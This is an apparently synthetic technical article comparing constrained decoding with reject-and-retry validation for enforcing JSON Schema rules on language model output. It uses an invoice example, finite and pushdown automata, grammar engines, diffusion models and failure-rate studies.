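# Constrained decoding versus reject-and-retry for enforcing rules on language model output

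## How a rule about a model's output can be enforced

Constrained decoding and reject-and-retry are two ways of making a language model's output obey fixed rules. This matters when another program reads the output, because a program such as a database or a payment system usually needs its input in one exact form. A language model on its own produces that form most of the time but not always. In constrained decoding, software rules out every continuation that would break a rule before the model adds each piece of text. Reject-and-retry lets the model finish, checks the whole result, and asks again if the check fails. Many systems use both, and their developers disagree about which method to rely on more.

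### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a short word, part of a longer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can write, often a hundred thousand or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software running the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it picks a special end token or when the output reaches a length limit set by the caller.

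A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picks are. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature $T=1$ are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.51 at $T=2$. "Temperature zero" is shorthand for always taking the top token.

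The same prompt can give different outputs on different runs, and any of them can contain an error. The chance of an error grows with the length of the output. Suppose a record takes 400 tokens and each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking the format. Then only about 67% of records will follow the format, since $0.999^{400} \approx 0.67$. (These figures are invented, and real errors aren't independent of one another.) Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but not the errors, because the most likely token can be wrong. Careful prompting helps, but according to an introduction from vLLM, a widely used engine for running models, the output may still break the format even when the prompt describes it and includes examples.

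### JSON, JSON Schema and an invoice

A person can interpret "Total: roughly €555, see below", but a payment program can't. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper et al., 2025) lists web navigation, data extraction and tool use as tasks where a machine often reads the output, so the output must follow a predefined structure.

The usual structure is JSON, which Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, describes as "lightweight, text-based, language-independent". JSON writes data as named fields inside braces and lists inside square brackets. The running example from here on is a model that reads a supplier's invoice and returns a record like this one:

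```json
{
  "invoice_number": "INV-20417",
  "supplier": "Harrow Paper Ltd",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "issue_date": "2026-11-02",
  "due_date": "2026-12-02",
  "items": [
    {"description": "A4 paper, 40 boxes", "amount": 520.00},
    {"description": "Delivery", "amount": 35.00}
  ],
  "total": 555.00
}
```

Being JSON is a weak requirement, since even a shopping list can be written as JSON. To state which fields a record must have and what may go in them, programmers use JSON Schema, a language for describing JSON documents that is itself written in JSON. The draft standard *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) treats a schema as the description of a set of documents, and defines a validator as a process that tests whether a given document belongs to that set. Here, "validator" is used more broadly for any program that takes a finished output and reports whether it satisfies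 the rules, wherever the rules come from.

JSON Schema is widely used. The *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* of the IETF, which issues internet standards, lists the W3C, the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP and the OpenAPI Initiative among the organisations that refer to it. Yet according to JSON Schema (2026), the project's own site, every published version has been an Internet-Draft, which is formally only a proposal, and the new IETF text is so far little more than an edit of version 2020-12. The model providers whose documentation is cited below each support their own subset of the language, so "supports JSON Schema" can mean quite different things.

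The invoice record has six rules. Each is an output invariant, meaning a rule that every accepted output must satisfy, whatever the input.

| Rule | JSON Schema keyword |
|---|---|
| The invoice number matches a pattern: `INV-` and five digits | `pattern` |
| The currency comes from a fixed list | `enum` |
| There are at most 50 line items | `maxItems` |
| The total equals the sum of the line items | none |
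| The due date falls after the issue date | none |
| The supplier name occurs in the source document | none |

The even split comes from the design of JSON Schema. It can require each date to look like a date, and it can cap a number with `maximum`, but only at a value written into the schema, not at the value of another field in the record. No standard keyword adds up a list or compares two dates. The supplier rule depends on the original invoice, and Dusseault and colleagues forbid a validation keyword to accept or reject a document based on anything besides the schema and the document itself. They leave checks against outside data to separate software. Once the record exists, a few lines of ordinary code can check all three rules that have no keyword.

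### Two loops

Constrained decoding puts the rules inside the sampling loop. Geng and colleagues write it out as an algorithm, which in simplified form goes:

```
output = empty
repeat:
    allowed = mask(rules, output)      # tokens that may come next
    p = model(prompt + output)         # probability of every token
    p = 0 for tokens not in allowed; rescale the rest to sum to 1
    token = sample(p)
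    if token is END: return output
    append token to output
```

The list of allowed tokens is the token mask, and it changes at every step. Suppose the model has just written the opening quotation mark of the currency value, and its next-token probabilities are 0.50 for `EUR`, 0.30 for `€`, 0.15 for `USD` and 0.05 for `GBP`. The fixed list contains only the three-letter codes, so the mask sets `€` to zero. The other three share out its probability in proportion and end up at 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. The euro sign cannot appear there, however strongly the model favours it. Software that turns a schema into such masks goes by the name of grammar engine, and a provider that runs one on its own servers offers native structured output. (Much of the literature says "structured decoding" or "guided decoding" for constrained decoding. They are the same thing.)

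Reject-and-retry leaves the sampling loop alone and wraps another loop around it:

```
repeat up to N times:
    output = generate(prompt)          # ordinary, unconstrained writing
    errors = validate(output, rules)
    if no errors: return output
    optionally, add errors to the prompt
report failure
```

With the probabilities above, the model writes `€` in 30% of attempts, and the validator discards the whole record each time, including any line items the model got right. But the validator runs on a finished record, so it can check the total with one addition and one comparison. The mask has to allow or block a token while most of the record may still be missing.

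Instructor is a Python library built around reject-and-retry. According to its *Retry Mechanisms* guide, the library formats validation errors as a message, adds the message to the prompt and asks the model again. A setting of two retries allows three attempts in all. The default is zero, so the library checks the output but does not retry unless the developer changes the setting.

A single request can also use both loops. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's documentation for its native mode, lists `pattern`, `enum` and `maxItems` as supported, except that fine-tuned models lack `pattern` and `maxItems`. On its other models, the mask can therefore enforce all three invoice rules that have a keyword. *Structured outputs*, the equivalent page for Anthropic's Claude models, lists `enum` and simple patterns as supported, but not an upper limit on list length. A request containing an unsupported keyword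 returns an error. Most of Anthropic's client libraries have helpers that avoid this error by removing the keyword from the schema and writing it into the field's description for the model to read. Helpers that validate responses then check the reply against the original schema. So even if the developer writes the same schema for both providers, the 50-item limit may be enforced by a mask at OpenAI and by a check on the finished output at Anthropic.

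### What "guarantee" can mean

Advocates of constrained decoding and advocates of reject-and-retry both claim guarantees, but "guarantee" can mean at least three things: that the model never produces an invalid output, that the program never accepts one, or that the program always receives a valid one.

In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick write that under constrained decoding the model "cannot produce invalid output", while under reject-and-retry "you don't accept invalid output". They call this the same guarantee with a different enforcement point. That description is reasonable for downstream code, which receives only valid records either way, as long as both methods can enforce the rule and a record arrives at all.

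Constrained decoding is meant to guarantee valid output, but the guarantee covers only the rules in the mask. A Claude response with 51 line items, for example, breaks no rule that Anthropic's decoder enforces. Even for rules in the mask, Anthropic documents three exceptions. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds, it returns the refusal in place of the record, with an ordinary success code and a charge for the tokens. An output that hits the length limit stops partway. A value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation, typically in a word after a space, with no error or other signal. This probably doesn't affect currency codes, but it might affect payment terms such as "Net 30 days", and a program that compares strings exactly would then fail to recognise the value.

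OpenAI advertises "no need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses", but it also lists refusals and cut-off outputs as cases where the response may not match the schema. The API marks both cases, so a program can test for them. Without that test, a program has a weaker guarantee than the advertisement suggests.

Reject-and-retry can guarantee that no invalid output is accepted, for any rule that a validator can check, including rules about an invoice's total, dates and supplier name. How well this works depends on the validator. A supplier check that ignores case and punctuation will accept names that a stricter check would reject, while one that requires an exact match will reject a correct name that the invoice splits across two lines. A constrained decoding system can offer the same guarantee if it borrows the validation step from reject-and-retry and runs it on the finished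 output.

Neither method guarantees a valid output. The pseudocode for reject-and-retry ends by reporting a failure. Instructor raises an exception when the retries run out, and warns that the model may be unable to fix some errors. A few more attempts don't always make the risk of failure negligible. Lee and colleagues tested retries on 9,558 real schemas with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The first attempt produced a valid output for 86% of the schemas, and up to five retries raised that to only 94%. If every attempt had the same 86% chance of passing, independently of the others, all six would fail in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, not 6% of them. The failures probably cluster on certain schemas, where the model almost never succeeds and retrying doesn't help much.

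Constrained decoding can also fail to produce a complete output, though less obviously, because a mask blocks tokens that break the rule but doesn't make the model finish. The description of a line item is a string with no maximum length, so another character is always legal and the model can keep writing until it reaches the length limit. Ted Sanders of OpenAI described this failure in 2024, in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A confused model can get stuck printing "technically valid output forever without ever closing the object", while the caller waits and pays for the useless tokens. Sanders called such failures rarer than ordinary ones but more catastrophic. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a mask alone can't force even a good model to finish unless the schema limits the length of every part.

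### Where users of the two methods disagree

Much of the argument is about which rules each method can enforce. Half of the invoice rules have no JSON Schema keyword, which seems to favor checking finished output. Defenders of masks can answer that a mask need not come from JSON Schema, and that a program could work out from a partial record which totals are still possible. The strength of that answer depends partly on theory and partly on existing software, because a grammar engine can't enforce a rule if it rejects the schema, even if it could enforce the rule in principle.

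Constrained decoding may also reduce accuracy. When the mask removes a token that the model gave a high probability, the model has to continue from text it would probably not have generated, and the rest of the answer might be worse. However, Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding raised scores on their tasks by up to 4%. Any loss in accuracy from answering in a required format instead of free text is called the format tax. Reject-and-retry may cause the same loss, since its prompts usually ask for the same format.

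Hidden errors are harder to measure. The invoice example in Anthropic's documentation requires a customer name as a string, but the full source text is "Invoice #12345, Date: 2024-01-15, Total: $500.00", which names no customer. If the model made up a plausible company name, the output would satisfy every enforced rule and still be wrong. OpenAI warns of this when the input is unrelated to the schema. Without the mask, the model might have replied in prose that no customer was named, and someone would have noticed the resulting parse error. Retries can also cause hidden errors. In the example in Instructor's guide, the source prices a pen at −5, but a rule requires prices to be positive, so the library asks the model for a correction. The model can satisfy the rule only by returning a price that isn't in the source.

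The two methods also differ in overhead. Constrained decoding has to compile the schema before its first use and compute a mask at every token, though good engines hide much of that work and some even speed up generation. Reject-and-retry adds no extra work when the first attempt passes, but it has to generate a whole new output each time an attempt fails. Its overhead therefore depends on the acceptance rate, the probability that a single unconstrained attempt passes the validator.

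## The case for constraining generation

Advocates of constrained decoding consider most retries wasteful, because a mask can prevent the format errors that cause them. These advocates include Microsoft's Guidance team, the developers of the XGrammar engine, OpenAI, and .txt, a company that grew out of the Outlines library. They argue that a masked model can't produce invalid output, so one pass is enough, and that masking makes models usable even if they are too weak to follow a format reliably.

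The benefit should be largest for weak models. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) measured it on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, using XML code and function calls, which are JSON records that name a piece of software to run and its inputs. Masking raised the share of syntactically correct output from 80% to 100% for XML and from 62% to 100% for function calls. Many of the failures without a mask were trivial, such as an explanation added around the code or a value of the wrong type, but they made the output useless to another program. The test covered only syntax, so it doesn't show how many of the additional valid function calls had the right inputs.

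### From a schema to a mask

In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper behind Outlines, Willard and Louf introduced the method that made masks quick to compute. They later founded .txt. The method starts from a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. `INV-[0-9]{5}` matches `INV-` followed by five digits, and `"(EUR|USD|GBP)"` matches one of three currency codes in quotation marks. If a record's fields come in a fixed order, a grammar engine can join such patterns into one long expression for the whole record.

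The engine then converts the expression into a finite automaton, a machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Formally, it is a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$, where $Q$ is the set of states, $\Sigma$ is the set of characters, $\delta$ gives the next state for each state and character, $q_0$ is the starting state, and $F$ is the set of accepting states. A text matches the pattern if reading it from $q_0$ ends in an accepting state. The automaton stores only its current state, so a limit of 50 line items needs separate states for the first item, the second, and so on up to the fiftieth.

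A model picks tokens rather than characters, so the engine has to read every character of a token before it can allow that token. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives the condition exactly. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $\delta^*(q,w)$ is the state that the automaton reaches by reading the whole token $w$ from state $q$, the allowed tokens are

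$$V_{\text{valid}}(q) = \{\, w \in \mathcal{V} : \delta^*(q,w) \in Q_{\text{live}} \,\}$$

A live state is one from which the automaton can still reach an accepting state.

Most earlier software tested the entire vocabulary at every step, and some also reread the output from the beginning each time. Willard and Louf pointed out that the mask depends only on the current state. An engine can therefore compute a mask for each state before generation starts and store the masks in an index. During generation it looks up the mask for the current state, and the average lookup time doesn't grow with vocabulary size.

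### The currency field by hand

The automaton for `"(EUR|USD|GBP)"` needs ten states. To keep the masks short, suppose the vocabulary has only 17 tokens and an end token. Ten are single characters: `"`, `,`, `E`, `U`, `R`, `S`, `D`, `G`, `B` and `P`. The other seven are `EU`, `EUR`, `US`, `USD`, `GBP`, `€` and `",`.

| State | Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | `"` |
| 1 | `"` | `E`, `EU`, `EUR`, `U`, `US`, `USD`, `G`, `GBP` |
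| 2 | `"E` | `U` |
| 3 | `"EU` | `R` |
| 4 | `"U` | `S` |
| 5 | `"US` | `D` |
| 6 | `"G` | `B` |
| 7 | `"GB` | `P` |
| 8 | `"EUR`, `"USD` or `"GBP` | `"` |
| 9 | the complete value | end token |

The three codes share state 8 because the same text has to follow each of them. In state 2, the next character must be `U`, but the mask still blocks `US`, because no code begins with `EUS`. No state allows the euro sign, so it is in none of the masks.

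State 2 would be a dead end if the vocabulary had no token for a lone `U`. The automaton could still reach an accepting state, but the model would have no token to take it there. Real vocabularies avoid this problem because they include a token for every byte, according to the documentation of LLGuidance, the Guidance team's current engine. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and a character such as `€` takes up several. Some tokens contain only part of a character, so Dong and colleagues built their automaton to read bytes.

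LLGuidance computes masks during generation instead of storing them in advance. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which `US` hangs below `U` and `USD` below `US`, and checks the tree against the grammar at each step. In state 2 it accepts `U`, rejects `US` and skips everything below, so it never tests `USD`. The Guidance team argues that storing masks for every state slows startup and limits how complex a schema can be. Both approaches can compute the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, because the mask and the model's next prediction depend only on tokens already written. If the mask is ready first, it adds almost no delay.

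### Nested data

A finite automaton can't handle unlimited nesting, because every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket and a fixed number of states isn't enough to track how many are still open. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema for web pages in which each component can contain more components of the same kind.

Context-free grammars can describe such data. These grammars are sets of named rules that can refer to one another and to themselves, so a rule for a line item can include a list of line items. The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton. In XGrammar, it consists of a stack and a small automaton for each rule. The stack is a list on which the machine adds and removes entries only at the top. When one rule refers to another, the machine records its return point on the stack and starts on the new rule. When that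 rule ends, the machine removes the entry and resumes at the return point.

Suppose a supplier sells bundles, so a line item on the invoice can end with its own list of items. The model has just written an item's amount, and one candidate for the next token is `}]}`. If the item is inside a bundle, the token legally closes the item, the bundle's list and the bundle. For an item in the main list, the last brace would close the invoice before the model has written the total. The machine is at the same place in the same rule in both cases, and only the entries further down the stack differ.

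The stack can take infinitely many forms, so no engine can store a mask for each one. Most tokens don't reach the end of the current rule, so XGrammar, by Dong and colleagues, decides those in advance for each position in the grammar and checks the rest against the full stack during generation. With the JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, only 1,134 tokens needed the full stack. XGrammar cuts this number to 120 by also ruling out tokens that would be invalid whatever the stack contains. For example, a letter can never directly follow the quotation mark that closes a string. LLGuidance instead puts a fast word-level reader in front of a slower grammar parser, and needs the parser for 0.1% to 1% of tokens.

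When a text has several readings under a grammar, XGrammar keeps a separate stack for each and allows any token that at least one of them permits. The number of readings can grow exponentially, which *XGrammar-2* (2026) gives as the reason for switching to Earley parsing, a method LLGuidance also uses.

### Tokens that cross boundaries

The table for the currency field blocks the token `",` in state 8 because the value ends at the quotation mark. In a full invoice, a comma comes next, so the token would be legal. Tokens like this are common in JSON. LLGuidance's documentation shows how Llama's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens. One of them is `","`, which closes a string, separates two fields and opens the next field name. An engine that checks tokens against one grammar symbol at a time will block it.

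The output would still be valid, because the model could write the same characters as three separate tokens. But in its training text, those characters were nearly always one token, and once the mask blocks that token, the model may write something else entirely. In an example from *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, the model would have written a space and a quotation mark as a single token. A naive mask allowed them only as separate tokens, and the model wrote a tab instead. The tab was legal JSON but unlikely text for this model, and a run of such choices can lower the quality of the answer. To avoid this, an engine has to follow each token across all the grammar symbols it covers, as XGrammar and LLGuidance do.

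The same mismatch can arise where the prompt ends and the model's output begins. Guidance's *The Art of Prompt Design* demonstrates this with StableLM, a small model from 2023. When a prompt ended in `http:`, the model continued with a space and then `//www.google.com`, which broke the link. When the prompt ended in `http`, it completed the link correctly. The tokenizer had merged `://` into a single token in the training data, so a colon on its own was evidence that two slashes did not follow. About 70% of the 10,000 most common tokens in the model's vocabulary begin a longer token and can cause the same problem at the end of a prompt.

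Guidance's remedy, called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and uses a mask to make the model's next token begin with the removed text. In the example, it removes the colon, and the model can then choose `://`. Some developers train models on randomly varied tokenization, which makes them less sensitive to such boundaries but, according to Guidance, doesn't remove the bias.

### Text the model need not generate

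In the table for the currency field, state 1 is the only state with a choice of next character. Once the model has written `E`, the only legal continuation is `UR"`. Much of a JSON record is predetermined in the same way, because the schema fixes the field names and the punctuation. An engine can insert this text directly instead of having the model generate it token by token. The model still has to process the inserted tokens before it continues, but it can process them in a single pass, as it does with a prompt. JSON permits any amount of white space between its parts, so inserting text works best when the engine also fixes the spacing.

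*SGLang* (2023), a system for running language models, uses a compressed automaton that combines a chain of forced characters into a single step. LLGuidance calls the inserted pieces fast-forward tokens.

Tokenization complicates this too, because an automaton may force a string of characters without determining how to split it into tokens. If the software splits it in an unusual way, the model has to continue from a sequence it rarely saw in training. The inserted text may also need to merge with a token the model has already written. The engine then has to remove a few tokens, tokenize the combined text again and return the automaton to the matching state. XGrammar keeps a history of its stacks partly to allow this rollback. vLLM's code for running LLGuidance still lists inserting forced text as future work, with a comment that forced tokens are only safe for tokenizers that split text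 in one standard way.

### From database queries to OpenAI's 100%

Constrained decoding is older than today's chatbots. Dong and colleagues cite work from 2019, and Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) built PICARD, an influential early system, for models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Models trained for this task often wrote queries that no database could run. PICARD parsed each query as the model wrote it and rejected inadmissible tokens at every step. With PICARD, models that had been passable matched or beat the best systems on two standard tests.

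Microsoft released the Guidance library in 2023, and Outlines appeared the same year. By then, Willison notes, tools such as jsonformer and the grammar feature of llama.cpp could guarantee the format of output from models with downloadable weights, while OpenAI's JSON mode did not guarantee any particular schema. OpenAI added that guarantee on 6 August 2024 with Structured Outputs, which it said was partly inspired by Outlines, jsonformer and Guidance. By May 2025 it had moved the feature to LLGuidance.

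OpenAI's announcement reported that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with Structured Outputs scored 100% in its own tests on complex schemas, while gpt-4-0613, a model from the year before, scored "less than 40%". Because these are different models, the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of constrained decoding. A better comparison is the 93% that the newer model scored without constraints, after OpenAI had trained it to follow complicated schemas. Constrained decoding therefore added seven percentage points, and most of the improvement over the older model came without it.

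A seven-point gap can still matter a great deal. A company that processes 100,000 invoices a day at 93% would have 7,000 failures to handle each day. But a 93% success rate also supports the case for reject-and-retry, because a model that succeeds that often doesn't need many retries. OpenAI did not publish the schemas, so it's hard to say how well either argument applies to other work.

### When the guarantee holds

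A correct mask ensures that the text so far can always be extended into a valid output. It also blocks the end token until the output is complete, so any output that ends by itself is valid. The guarantee doesn't hold when something else, such as a length limit, cuts the output off. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its definition of a reliable constraint, like most earlier ones, ignores the maximum output length, which real requests usually have.

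A model can reach its token limit before completing its output if it never finishes a string, or if the schema allows unlimited nesting. OpenAI's web-page schema, for example, always allows another component inside the current one, so the model can keep opening components until it runs out of tokens, with every bracket still unclosed. A document can still end under that schema because a component's list of children can be empty. If the schema required at least one child each time, no finite document could satisfy it, and an engine should reject it before generation starts.

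Developers can limit the depth of nesting in the schema. An engine could also count the remaining tokens and block any choice that would leave too few for the shortest valid ending. The record would then always close within the token limit, but perhaps with half the line items missing, which may be worse than an obvious failure.

OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately exempt refusals from the schema. A strict mask for the invoice schema would block the first word of "Sorry, I can't help with that" and force the model to write an invoice. Developers who run their own engine can write the same exception into the grammar. An example in LLGuidance's documentation allows free reasoning first, followed by either an address in JSON or a sentence that begins "Sorry, I can't help you". The grammar still covers every possible output, but the receiving program has to handle two kinds of output. At launch,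 OpenAI's feature also couldn't guarantee that function calls made in parallel would match their schemas, so developers who needed the guarantee had to turn parallel calls off.

### Models that don't write from left to right

The token masks described so far are designed for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks, predict every blank at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat until no blanks remain, so they may fill in a word near the end before the beginning.

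Suppose such a model fills in the currency code one letter per position, and assigns probability only to `EUR` and `USD`, half to each. The first letter is then equally likely to be `E` or `U`, the second `U` or `S`, and the third `R` or `D`. Each of these letters belongs to a valid code, so a separate mask for each position would block none of them. But if the model draws the three letters independently, six of the eight equally likely results, such as `ESR`, are not currency codes, and 75% of attempts fail on average.

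Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, check whether each proposed token leaves gaps that can still be filled to give valid text. Their program builds an automaton that describes every way of filling the gaps, then checks whether any of the resulting texts satisfies the grammar. If none does, it rejects the token and the model proposes another. The method guarantees valid output "up to sampling timeouts". Its check assumes that each gap can hold any amount of text.

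Zhang and colleagues show how that assumption can fail. In the programming language C, the parentheses after `for` must contain two semicolons, which are typically two tokens. If only one blank remains between the parentheses, the program can't be completed, but Mündler and colleagues' check would accept it. Zhang and colleagues instead fill the blanks with a few samples from the model's predictions and use an ordinary parser to check whether any of the results can lead to a valid program. In a trial on C++ code that could certainly be completed, ten samples were enough to find a valid filling about 98% of the time. However, the method will occasionally reject a good token.

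*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, July 2026) presents a method that samples all the positions jointly, without trial and error. In the currency example, it would give `EUR` and `USD` a probability of one half each and every other combination zero. Long outputs have too many combinations to list, so the algorithm works backwards through the automaton and adds up the probability of all valid endings from each state. It then draws the tokens using those sums as weights. The method works only for rules that a finite automaton can express, which excludes unlimited nesting.

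Dang and Ermon tested it on Dream-7B, a diffusion model with downloadable weights, using function calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference call exactly.

| Dream-7B, live function calls in JSON | Valid without constraint | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
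| Temperature 1 | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |

When the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 22.3% without constraints, but by only 2.5 points, to 69.0%, with them. Most of the unconstrained drop seems to come from formatting errors, because 74% of the valid outputs were correct at temperature 0 and 71% at temperature 1, although the valid outputs at each temperature may come from different questions.

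Dream-7B is an extreme case. LLaDA-8B, the other diffusion model in the study, fell only from 59.6% to 56.6% without constraints, and scored 63.3% with them at temperature 1. But Dream's results support the claim that constraints can make a weak model usable. When Dream had to write the function calls in Python syntax at temperature 0, constraints raised its score from 22.4% to 69.7%, close to the 70.8% of the conventional Llama-3.1-8B.

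The benefit depended heavily on the task. On Spider, a set of database questions, 72.2% of Dream's unconstrained queries at temperature 0 satisfied the rules. Constraints raised that to 100%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%, so almost all of the newly valid queries were still wrong.

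## The case for checking the finished output and retrying

A program that runs each finished database query can catch some of the errors that constraints missed on Spider, because it can check the whole query and the database's reply. Advocates of reject-and-retry prefer to enforce rules once the output is finished. They include Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, and developers who use libraries such as Instructor.

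Advocates of checking and retrying argue mainly that the checking software already exists. Lee and colleagues point out that compilers, type checkers and schema validators are mature programs that handle full specifications. A grammar engine has to rebuild the specification as masks, and in their tests popular engines covered as few as half of real schemas. A company that takes invoices from people as well as from models probably needs a validator anyway.

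Instructor relies on Pydantic, a Python library in which a developer describes a record and attaches checks to it as ordinary functions, which can use data from outside the record. An example in Instructor's *Validation and Reasking* passes the source document to a check that rejects any quotation not found in it. A few similar lines would check the supplier's name on an invoice. The example also collapses white space before comparing, so a name split across two lines would pass. A check can also call another model, which allows rules that nobody can write as code, such as "don't say objectionable things". The guarantee is then weaker, because the second model can be wrong.

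Reject-and-retry also works with any model or provider, since it needs only the model's text. It should improve as models do, because a better model passes more often on the first attempt and the validator doesn't have to change. Lee and colleagues expect this to make a separate validator more practical than increasingly complex decoding. They still see a role for constrained decoding when a language is unfamiliar to the model, when output is needed quickly, or when the program gets only one attempt. Retries suit JSON well, because models are trained on so much of it.

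### Resampling, feedback and repair

The simplest response to a failed check is resampling, in which the program discards the output and sends the same prompt again. Every attempt therefore has the same chance of passing. Resampling preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. It needs a temperature above zero, since otherwise the model will usually write the same invalid output again.

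Instructor uses retry with feedback. It keeps the failed output in the conversation and adds a request that begins "Please correct the function call; errors encountered:" followed by Pydantic's error text, so the prompt gets longer with each retry.

A third option is to repair the output without calling the model again. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown fence, a pair of three-backtick lines that chat interfaces use to display code. A JSON parser fails at the first backtick. The small library *llm-json-repair*, documented on Docs.rs, removes fences, extracts the first complete object or list from any surrounding prose, and deletes trailing commas. Asking the model to stop adding fences is less reliable. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a word game around a very small model on a phone, reports fences in roughly 20–30% of outputs even when the prompt prohibited them.

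Vaibhav Gupta, whose company makes BAML, a language for calling models, objects to using a model to fix a stray comma. In *Prompting vs JSON Mode vs Function Calling vs Constrained Generation vs SAP*, he proposes saving retries for logical errors, such as an age that doesn't match a birth year, and sending the model only the error and the fields involved. BAML's parser searches for the smallest set of edits that makes an output fit the schema. It can rename a misnamed field or put a single string into a list where the schema requires a list.

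Edits like these are guesses, and some are risky. AI SDK's *Repair Malformed JSON with jsonrepair* lists truncated responses among the problems it addresses. If a repair program closes the open brackets of a truncated invoice, the JSON will parse but some line items may be missing. The invoice record ends with its total, so the total would be missing too, and a validator would detect that. If the total came first, only the rule about the sum would catch the error.

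These methods can also be combined. Nam's *Function Calling Harness* describes AutoBe, an agent that generates server software by filling in deeply nested JSON. AutoBe repairs each output and validates it. If it finds errors, it marks them as comments on the model's JSON and asks the model to try again. One model, qwen3-coder-next, produced valid data types on only 6.75% of first tries, yet at least 99.8% of AutoBe's final output compiled. These percentages measure different things, so the gap between them isn't the effect of retries alone. Repair was essential for the Qwen 3.5 models because, on every attempt, they wrote the value of every field with several permitted types as a quoted string, which resampling could not have fixed.

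### An invoice on its second attempt

Suppose a model reads the invoice from Harrow Paper and leaves out the delivery charge:

```json
{
  "invoice_number": "INV-20417",
  "supplier": "Harrow Paper Ltd",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "issue_date": "2026-11-02",
  "due_date": "2026-12-02",
  "items": [
    {"description": "A4 paper, 40 boxes", "amount": 520.00}
  ],
  "total": 555.00
}
```

This record satisfies every rule that has a JSON Schema keyword. The developer has written the rule about the sum as a Pydantic validator:

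```python
@model_validator(mode="after")
def total_matches_items(self):
    s = sum(item.amount for item in self.items)
    if abs(s - self.total) > 0.005:
        raise ValueError(f"total is {self.total:.2f} "
                         f"but the items add up to {s:.2f}")
    return self
```

The half-cent tolerance is there because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. Pydantic reports the failure, here slightly shortened, as:

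```
1 validation error for Invoice
  Value error, total is 555.00 but the items add up to 520.00
```

The program sends this message back with the failed record. On the second attempt the model returns the same record with a complete list of items, and the sum is now correct:

```json
"items": [
  {"description": "A4 paper, 40 boxes", "amount": 520.00},
  {"description": "Delivery", "amount": 35.00}
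]
```

The model could also have passed the check by changing the total to 520.00, since the message doesn't show which number is wrong. A more careful message would include an instruction to compare the items and the total with the original invoice.

Pydantic can't check any field until the JSON parses, and it runs a validator for the whole record only after every field has passed its own checks. If the first attempt had also had a fence and a four-digit invoice number, the first error message would have covered only the fence, the second only the invoice number, and the third only the total. A model that fixed only the reported error each time would pass on its fourth attempt, the last one available with three retries.

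### Nine models and 3,997 attempts

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) studied how such loops fail in practice by running nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step question-answering pipeline. The model first identified the people, places and other entities in a question, then listed facts about them, then wrote an answer. The prompt for each step included that step's Pydantic schema and an instruction to return only JSON. If an output failed, the program returned the error and allowed up to three retries. The questions came from HotpotQA, a general question-answering set, and FinanceBench, a financial one.

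The 3,997 attempts, all from August 2026, included 2,896 first attempts, of which 75.7% passed. Retries then repaired 679 of the 704 that failed, and 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Seven of the nine models completed every run, but the share of individual attempts that failed ranged from 3.5% to 66.1%:

| Model | Failed attempts | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier breaks its pattern |
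| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier breaks its pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier breaks its pattern |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier breaks its pattern |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text too long |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Schema returned in place of a record |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Markdown fence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Markdown fence |

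Models with similar failure rates can need different fixes. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o all failed on about 15% of attempts, each for a different main reason. In one typical pattern failure, a GPT-5.6 model had to give a street address an identifier beginning with a letter. It wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the address but starts with a digit.

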